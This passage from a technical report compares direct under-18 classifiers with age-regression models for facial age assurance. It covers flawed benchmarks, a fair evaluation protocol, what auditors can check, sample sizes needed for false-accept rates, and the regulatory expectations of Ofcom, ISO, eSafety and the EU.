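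One of those collections contains 4,019 photographs, of which 97% show minors, so a classifier could do well on them by recognising the cameras or surroundings instead of the signs of age. The paper also doesn't specify whether the training and test photographs show different people, although each person in that collection appears at least 12 times.

The paper's other baselines are more comparable, because they fed existing features to the same kind of classifying network and trained on the same photographs. The best of them, which used features from a face-recognition network called VGG-Face, reached 89.45% on the Multi-Ethnicity dataset and 70.44% on the mugshots, so the new features added about 2.7 percentage points on each. This comparison doesn't measure the benefit of yes/no labels, because all of these systems trained on them.

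Accuracy near the legal age was also much lower than the overall figure. Among people aged 16 to 19 in the Multi-Ethnicity dataset, the new classifier was right 64.58% of the time and the VGG-Face version 58.33%. Guessing would give about 50%. A test with many small children and older adults can make an adulthood classifier seem far more useful than it would be for checking ages at a bar.

### The loss compared with the data and the network

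Paplhám and Franc tested whether specialised losses make age estimates more accurate when everything else stays the same. They used a standard image network, ResNet-50, and changed only its last layer and loss. They trained it on six collections from three starting points: random weights, weights pre-trained on general images, and weights pre-trained on general images and then on a large set of faces with known ages.

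They found no significant advantage over ordinary cross-entropy after pre-training, and none on datasets absent from the training data, whatever the starting point. Changing the network affected the MAE more than changing the loss did, and the amount of pre-training data had the largest effect. Their significance test compares how the methods rank across a handful of datasets, so it could miss a small improvement, but the results still make the large gains in earlier papers look doubtful.

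Paplhám and Franc attribute many of those gains to how researchers split their data. MORPH has several photographs of each person, often taken at the same age. If researchers split the photographs at random, the same people can appear in both the training and test sets, and a network can score well by memorizing their faces. Only about 10% of the papers that used MORPH kept all of each person's photographs in the same set. Many papers also changed the network or the image preparation along with the loss, then credited the loss with the improvement.

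Gaul and colleagues' results show how much the training data can matter. They trained the same FaRL-based network, with the same loss, on one collection at a time. On FG-NET, which contains many children, the MAE was 4.39 years after training on CLAP2016 and 23.13 years after training on CACD2000. When the networks shared one training set, the choice of outputs hardly affected the MAE on the main test. It was 4.07 years for the network with an age output and four yes/no outputs, and 4.05 years both for the network that predicts only an age distribution and for one that predicts a single number.

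The outputs mattered more when Gaul and colleagues also retrained part of the image encoder. The next table gives the MAE on photographs from collections not used in training.

| Outputs | Encoder unchanged | Encoder retrained from its fifth block |
|---|---|---|
| Age distribution and four yes/no outputs | 4.21 years | 4.22 years |
| Age distribution only | 4.23 years | 4.56 years |
| Single number | 4.08 years | 4.85 years |

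Predicting a single number gave the lowest error when the encoder was frozen, but the highest when the whole network was retrained. Retraining barely affected the network with yes/no outputs, perhaps because the extra outputs stopped the encoder from adapting too closely to its training photographs. Results from a frozen encoder therefore may not carry over to a fully retrained network.

We can't tell from these MAE comparisons which approach is better for under-age decisions. Paplhám and Franc's methods all predict ages, so their benchmark doesn't include a direct classifier for 18. Networks with the same MAE can also differ in how well they place people in age groups. Gaul and colleagues compared their final network with an earlier one on faces aged 0 to 25, with and without a black bar over the eyes. The MAEs were almost equal, at 4.11 years for their final network and 4.07 for the earlier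 one, but the final network put 47.6% of the faces in the correct one of five age groups, compared with 39.2% for the earlier one.

### A protocol for a fair test

A better experiment would compare four ways of making the same decision:

- a direct classifier trained only on "under 18" and "18 or over";
- an age-distribution model with a cutoff on its mean;
- the same age-distribution model with a cutoff on its total probability below 18;
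- the under-18 output of a multi-head model that also estimates age.

The mean and the total probability come from the same trained network, so any difference between their results must come from the decision rule. Comparing the total probability with the direct classifier shows whether exact ages or yes/no labels are better for training. Comparing the direct classifier with the multi-head model shows whether also learning ages improves the under-18 score.

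Every network should start from the same pre-trained encoder and train on the same photographs of people with verified dates of birth. Paplhám and Franc recommend keeping all photographs of a person in only one of the training, validation and test sets. Researchers should try the same number of settings for each network, including different ways of balancing ages. They should choose settings by the share of adults refused at a fixed false accept rate, not by MAE.

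To compare the networks at the same false accept rate, researchers should set each network's cutoff on the validation photographs so that, for example, 1% of 17-year-olds pass. They should then apply the cutoffs unchanged to the test photographs and report the actual false accept rate and the share of adults refused. Gaul and colleagues set their cutoffs on the main test itself, which treats the networks equally, but a service has to choose its cutoff before it knows who will apply.

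Measuring a pass rate as low as 1% requires testing many 17-year-olds. If 20 of 2,000 pass, the true rate could be from about 0.6% to 1.5%. Even NIST's collections become small when divided into groups. In Hanaoka and colleagues' 2024 analysis of application photographs, the smallest group of 17-year-olds was 316 males born in West Africa, of whom about three would pass at a rate of 1%. The researchers could add a second comparison at 5%, where chance has less influence on the position of the cutoff.

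The report should give false accepts separately for ages 14, 15, 16 and 17, and false refusals for each age from 18 to at least 25. Two methods that accept the same share of 17-year-olds can accept different shares of 15-year-olds, and an average over all adults would hide how often the youngest are refused.

All four methods should judge the same people, because this makes small differences easier to detect. Suppose 1,000 20-year-olds take the test. The direct classifier and the thresholded mean both refuse the same 600 of them. The classifier alone refuses another 60, and the thresholded mean alone refuses another 100. The thresholded mean therefore refuses 40 more people than the classifier, a difference more than three times its standard error of about 13. If the researchers treated the results as two separate samples, the standard error would be about 21, and they might dismiss the difference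 as chance.

**Repeated runs.** Training the same network twice gives somewhat different results because the starting weights and the order of the photographs vary. If the share of 20-year-olds refused has a standard deviation of two percentage points between runs, the difference between one run of each design has a standard deviation of 2.8 points. Averaging ten runs of each design reduces this to 0.9 points. Paplhám and Franc advise repeating an evaluation over several splits of the data and reporting the average with its standard deviation.

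The best design may depend on conditions that a service can't control, so the researchers should repeat the comparison under several of them. They could report results separately for sharp and blurred photographs, since using one cutoff for both should hurt the thresholded mean most. They could test on photographs from cameras that weren't used for the training data. They could also change a few percent of the recorded ages at random, where errors of many years should do more harm to the age-distribution model. In a separate test, they could record some minors as adults, which should do more harm to the direct classifier. Retraining every model on a tenth of the photographs would show whether exact ages help most when data are scarce.

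## What an auditor can check in each design

An auditor usually has a finished system, a group of people with verified birth dates, and whatever outputs the operator has kept. They can rarely train competing models under equal conditions. How much they can find out depends on whether the saved outputs are yes/no answers, scores or estimated ages.

### What the outputs reveal

Suppose an auditor tests five people on their 17th birthday. The legal age is 18, the challenge age is 25, and an age regressor estimates the five at 16.8, 21.3, 24.7, 25.2 and 31.0. From a log of yes/no answers, the auditor learns only that the system stopped three people and accepted two. With the estimates, they can also see that the third person's estimate was less than four months below the challenge age, that a challenge age of 26 would have stopped the fourth, and that the regressor overestimated the five people's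 ages by 6.8 years on average.

A direct classifier with a cutoff of 0.01 might give the same five people scores of 0.66, 0.14, 0.013, 0.008 and less than 0.001. If the operator keeps these scores, the auditor can again find the near miss and recompute the decisions at other cutoffs. But the auditor can't tell how wrong any single score is, because some minors will have low scores even if the model is calibrated. A large error in one estimated age doesn't prove a fault either, because the person may look older than they are.

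| What the auditor wants to do | Yes/no answers | Under-18 scores | Estimated ages | Age distributions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count false accepts at the current cutoff | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Recompute decisions at another cutoff | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Recompute decisions for another legal age | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Measure the error for one person in years | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Test the stated risk for each photograph | No | Yes, if they are probabilities | No | Yes |

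Hanaoka and colleagues let companies return scores on any scale, so a score need not be a probability. An auditor can move the cutoff on such a score, but can't check its calibration until someone has converted it into a probability.

Numeric outputs also make changes easier to detect. Suppose a regressor's estimates for 17-year-olds average 17 with a standard deviation of three years, and an update raises every estimate by one year. The share of 17-year-olds who pass a cutoff of 25 rises from 0.4% to 1.0%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the change at the usual 5% significance level, an auditor would have to test each version on about 3,000 in this age group using yes/no answers, but only about 140 using average estimates. Auditors of a direct classifier have much of the same advantage if its scores are retained, because an update that makes everyone look older also shifts the scores.

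Age estimates also let outsiders compare challenge ages. NIST's page on an algorithm from Daon, an Irish company, plots error rates against the challenge age, with separate curves by sex and region of birth. A service can look up the error rates at any challenge age it is considering. For a model that returned only yes or no, each curve would be a single point.

### When a readable number misleads

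Under the bell-curve assumption, a person with an estimated age of 24 has a 2% chance of being under 18 if the spread is three years and a 12% chance if it is five. A member of staff handling a complaint might treat 24 as comfortably above 18 without accounting for the spread.

Suppliers can add an interval to an age estimate, but readers then need to know how often it contains the true age. Ofcom's *Part 3 guidance on highly effective age assurance*, for UK user-to-user services, gives the example of an estimate of 25 with an interval of two years either way. In the 2024 results that Hanaoka and colleagues list for people aged 18 to 24, the lowest median error of any algorithm on any type of photograph was 1.7 years, so even that algorithm's estimates would need an interval wider than two years either way to contain the true age much more than half the time.

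Summary figures for a regressor can mislead too. A regressor with a low mean absolute error (MAE) can still produce many false accepts, as the earlier comparison of Unissey's and ROC's algorithms showed. Ofcom's guidance suggests true positive, false positive and false negative rates for methods with a yes/no result, but its examples for methods that estimate an age are the standard deviation, the mean absolute percentage error and the cumulative score, which is the share of people whose error is within a chosen number of years. None of these three measures counts false accepts. A regressor that added exactly eight years to everyone's age would have errors with a standard deviation of zero, and would pass every 17-year-old at a cutoff of 25. If 95% of 17-year-olds have an error of less than eight years, the other 5% could all be false accepts, or could all have estimates at least eight years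 too low.

The best argument for auditing a direct classifier is that its error rates measure how often it is wrong about whether someone is under 18, which is the legal question. An auditor can get the same figures from a regressor by applying its actual cutoff and counting the errors, but has to insist on this test when the supplier offers a mean absolute error (MAE) instead.

### Reading an output and explaining a model

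An auditor can understand what "estimated age 17" or "82% likely to be under 18" means, but not why the network produced it. Both numbers come from the same kind of network, with millions of parameters that no auditor can interpret. Hanaoka and colleagues could use numeric estimates to measure the persistent error in Noah Kalina's estimated age, but not to find its cause. They suggest that something in his appearance may cause it, or that the algorithms may respond to parts of the picture outside his face.

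A common way to look for causes is a saliency map, which highlights the pixels that most affect a network's output. A map that highlighted the background would be a useful warning. Jaws change with age, so a map that highlighted the jaw would leave the auditor unsure whether the network had judged it correctly. Saliency maps can be used on both an under-18 score and an estimated age, so they don't give either design an advantage.

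A more direct test changes one thing and compares the outputs. Hanaoka and colleagues compared border photographs of the same travellers with and without glasses, and four of the six algorithms made larger errors when people wore them. An auditor could repeat this with lighting, make-up or a false moustache. The effect would appear as a change in years for a regressor, such as "glasses add 1.5 years", and as a change in probability for a classifier that reports a score. If the system gives only yes/no answers, the auditor would notice only the people whose answer changed, and could miss an effect that applied to everyone. The test identifies a cause without explaining how the network works, but that is often enough to choose a remedy, such as asking people to take their glasses off.

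### Disclosure and what to keep

An estimated age, such as 43, reveals more about a person than a record that they are "over 18", and might interest an advertiser. Under the data minimisation principle in UK data-protection law, organisations are limited to the personal data they need for their purpose.

ISO's *Information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection* (2025), the framework standard ISO/IEC 27566-1, distinguishes the "age assurance provider", which establishes the result of an age check, from the "relying party", which uses it to decide on access. A provider with an age regressor can compare the estimate with the cutoff, delete the estimate and the photograph, and send the relying party only "over 18". The relying party then learns no more than it would from a direct classifier. The designs still differ in training, because a regressor needs data labelled with people's ages,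 while a classifier needs only labels showing which side of 18 they are on.

Deleting the age estimate also deletes the evidence an auditor would have used. Keeping an under-18 score instead is a partial compromise. Near the legal age, a score discloses apparent age almost as well as an estimate does. But people who look 40 and people who look 60 both score practically zero, so scores rounded to three decimal places disclose very little about older adults' apparent ages.

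Ofcom's *Age assurance duties under the Online Safety Act* (2024) tells services to comply with both the safety rules and the data-protection rules, not trade one off against the other. An operator can come close to doing both by keeping full outputs only for a test group of volunteers with verified birth dates. For ordinary users, it can log the decision, the software version and the cutoff, along with weekly totals of how many estimates or scores fell into each band. An auditor loses little, because the operator doesn't know most users' true ages and couldn't calculate the errors in their results anyway. The weekly totals would still reveal a sudden shift in estimates or scores.

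### Confirming the decision rule

An auditor can first check the rule that turns an output into a decision, because small details can change many outcomes. For example, Unissey uses "above 25" instead of "at or above 25". Rounding also matters. An estimate of 24.6 fails an "at or above 25" rule but passes if the software first rounds to the nearest year. Three of the six algorithms in NIST's 2024 test returned only whole years. Hanaoka and colleagues now ask companies for fractional estimates, although they note that some specifications for adult age checks require whole numbers.

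Official wording can be ambiguous too. In Ofcom's example of a challenge age of 25, users estimated to be under 25 need a further check, while those estimated to be over 25 don't. The example doesn't cover users estimated at exactly 25, who are a sizeable group if the software returns whole years. The auditor should test the rule with outputs just below, at and just above the cutoff. If the system returns only yes or no, the auditor will need access to the underlying number.

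An auditor also has to find out what happens when the software can't process a photograph. In NIST's 2024 results, this affected at most 0.3% of photographs in any of the groups tested, but a system that let those people through would give minors an easy way to pass the age check. ISO uses the term "fail safe" for a system that returns a safe result when something goes wrong.

Repeated attempts are a larger risk. NIST runs algorithms on stored photographs, so its error rates don't cover a teenager who tries again with different lighting or another expression. If a 17-year-old has a 2% chance of passing each attempt and the attempts are independent, the chance of passing at least once in five is 9.6%. Real attempts by one person resemble each other, so the true figure should be between 2% and 9.6%. An auditor can measure it by letting volunteers try as often as the service allows.

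### Testing single ages and groups

The test should report a separate error rate for each year of age around the legal age, so that a service can weight the rates by the ages of its own users. With ROC's 2024 rates for ages 14 to 17 and a cutoff of 25, the overall rate would be 5.6% if there were equal numbers at each age. If 17-year-olds made up 70% of the minors and the other ages 10% each, it would be 8.4%. The test also needs exact birth dates. NIST's mugshots come with only a year of birth, so an auditor can't tell from them whether someone was 17 or 18 when photographed.

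An auditor who checks results by sex and by ethnicity separately can miss a problem that appears only when the two are combined. With Dermalog's 2024 algorithm and a cutoff of 25, NIST's rates for 17-year-olds average 18% for females and 17.5% for people born in Eastern Europe, but the rate was 31% for females born in Eastern Europe and 4% for males born there.

To summarise such differences, Hanaoka and colleagues use the Gini coefficient, which is zero when all groups have the same error rate and rises as the rates diverge relative to their average. It doesn't measure how high the rates are. Among 17-year-olds, Unissey's algorithm had the lowest coefficient of the six (0.20), and Incode's and Yoti's had the highest (0.46). Yet Incode's worst rate for any group was 11%, while Unissey's average was 19%. An auditor who treated the coefficient as a measure of fairness would recommend Unissey's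 algorithm over Incode's, even though Unissey's admitted more minors from all twelve groups.

Ofcom also asks services to consider "error parity", which it describes as equal numbers of errors for different groups. Taken literally, that definition works only if the groups are the same size. Ten errors are 1% of a group of 1,000 but 10% of a group of 100. The auditor should compare error rates, separately for false accepts and false refusals. They should also repeat the comparison on poor photographs, because an algorithm with similar error rates across groups in a well-lit office may not have them on a cheap webcam.

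### How many people to test

If a system's true false accept rate for 17-year-olds is *r*, the chance that none of *n* independent 17-year-olds passes is (1 − *r*)ⁿ. With 300 people and a rate of 1%, this chance is just under 5%. An auditor who sees no false accepts among 300 people can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 1%, but not that it is zero. A quick approximation for the upper limit is 3/*n*, so supporting a limit of 0.1% takes about 3,000 people. Each false accept raises the number needed:

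| False accepts found | 17-year-olds needed to support a rate below 1% |
|---|---|
| 0 | 299 |
| 1 | 473 |
| 2 | 628 |
| 3 | 773 |

Good systems can also fail a test of 300 people. A system with a true false-accept rate of 0.5%, half the permitted level, would have no false accepts in only 22% of such tests. With 2,000 people, the auditor could allow up to 12 false accepts, and the same system would pass 79% of the time. The auditor should fix the sample size in advance, because a supplier who can keep adding people until the result is favourable will eventually succeed by chance.

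The figures apply to each group the auditor wants to make a claim about. Testing 300 17-year-olds in each of twelve combinations of sex and region would take 3,600 in total. A small group can easily look perfect. Using NIST's data, Hanaoka and colleagues give ROC's false accept rate for 17-year-old males born in Eastern Europe as 0.000, with a margin of error of 0.000. They calculated the margin by repeatedly resampling the test results, which can never produce a false accept if the results contain none. In a group of 316, the size of the smallest in that analysis, a result of zero would still be compatible with a true rate of up to 0.9%.

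An auditor can't count several photographs of one person as several people. NIST's border collection has about 4.3 photographs per traveller. If an auditor used 300 photographs of 100 minors, and each minor always got the same result, finding no false accepts would support an upper limit on the false accept rate no lower than about 3%.

An auditor needs fewer tests to measure false refusals than false acceptances because false refusals are much more common. If about 90% of 18-year-olds fail a challenge age of 25, an auditor can measure that share to within three percentage points by testing 400 of them.

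### Checking each new version

An audit covers one version of the software with one cutoff. The operator should record both with every decision and repeat the test on the same group of people after each update, including the calibration checks if the system uses probabilities. The auditor can then count how many people moved from refused to accepted and how many moved the other way. Average error can fall even when many individual estimates get worse. On 6.2 million visa photographs, the best algorithm in NIST's 2024 test had an MAE 1.2 years lower than the best one from 2014, but none of the six newer algorithms gave a closer estimate than the 2014 algorithm on more than 61% of the photographs.

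Performance can also change without an update, because the users change. Ofcom calls this "model drift" and expects services to monitor for it. One indicator it suggests is the percentage of users whom the system places in the correct age group. This is a weak indicator on its own, because if 50 of 1,000 users are minors, a system that accepts everyone is right 95% of the time. ISO's "classification accuracy", the percentage of all results that are correct, has the same weakness, so the auditor should ask for the two error rates separately.

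### What standards and regulators ask for

None of the main standards or regulators requires a direct classifier or an age regressor. ISO recognises several kinds of result, including an actual age, over or under a certain age, and within an age range, so the outputs of both designs qualify. It leaves the choice of method to policy makers and expects providers and services to publish or supply "practice statements" describing what they do. According to *Decoding ISO 27566-1*, a guide by the vendor Paravision, the standard deliberately omits fixed accuracy thresholds so that regulators can set their own. The accuracy criteria belong to a later part of the series. AVPA, the age-verification industry's trade association, reports in *ISO/IEC 27566-1* that the parts on methods and performance measurement are still in development. In 2024 IEEE, the engineering standards body, approved a separate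 standard, IEEE 2089.1, which defines standard levels of age assurance, according to AVPA's *What standards apply to age assurance*.

Ofcom has the most detailed expectations about evidence. It wants services to show that a method is technically accurate in laboratory tests, robust in real conditions, reliable and fair. The service, its supplier or an independent body can run the tests, and certification helps but doesn't prove compliance. Ofcom's *Guidance on highly effective age assurance and other Part 5 duties*, for services that publish their own pornography, also calls for a durable, up-to-date written record. The law firm Lewis Silkin's *A new age* (2025) reports that Ofcom decided against a numerical threshold, such as 99% accuracy, "at this stage".

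Ofcom's requirement that services using age estimation set a challenge age, such as 25, fits regressors more naturally than direct classifiers. A direct classifier for 18 has no estimated age to compare with 25, although a strict probability cutoff can have the same effect. A developer could follow the wording more literally by training a classifier on "under 25" and "25 or over". Its training would then focus on separating 24-year-olds from 26-year-olds, although the errors that matter are 17-year-olds who pass.

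Ofcom's *Report on the use of age assurance* (July 2026) found that some services had left out the challenge age or the check that a live person is in front of the camera. Ofcom urges services to carry out regular due diligence on their suppliers. It is more sceptical of "age inference" from users' activity, and wants services to replace or supplement it unless they have reliable evidence that it is highly effective. Its doubts are about the input, so they apply whether the model returns an age or a yes/no answer. ISO uses the terms differently. It classes the analysis of behaviour as age estimation and reserves "inference" for working out an age from verified facts.

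Australia's eSafety Commissioner, who oversees the minimum age of 16 for social media, takes a similar approach. Her guidance does not require a particular accuracy rating for age estimation, according to the Australian Government's *Press conference, Sydney*. *Under 16 social media ban*, a briefing by the law firm Corrs Chambers Westgarth, explains that platforms instead choose an acceptable error threshold based on their risks and users. They should also apply buffers to both estimation and inference, and keep records of continuing internal tests. The briefing lists third-party audits as one way to deal with attempts to get around the checks.

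In its 2025 guidelines on protecting minors under the Digital Services Act, the European Commission asks platforms to consider accuracy, reliability, robustness, intrusiveness and discrimination. For the riskiest content, such as pornography, it prefers age verification, which uses documents or digital credentials, to age estimation, which covers models of either design. The Commission has also developed an app that lets people prove they are over 18 without disclosing their date of birth.
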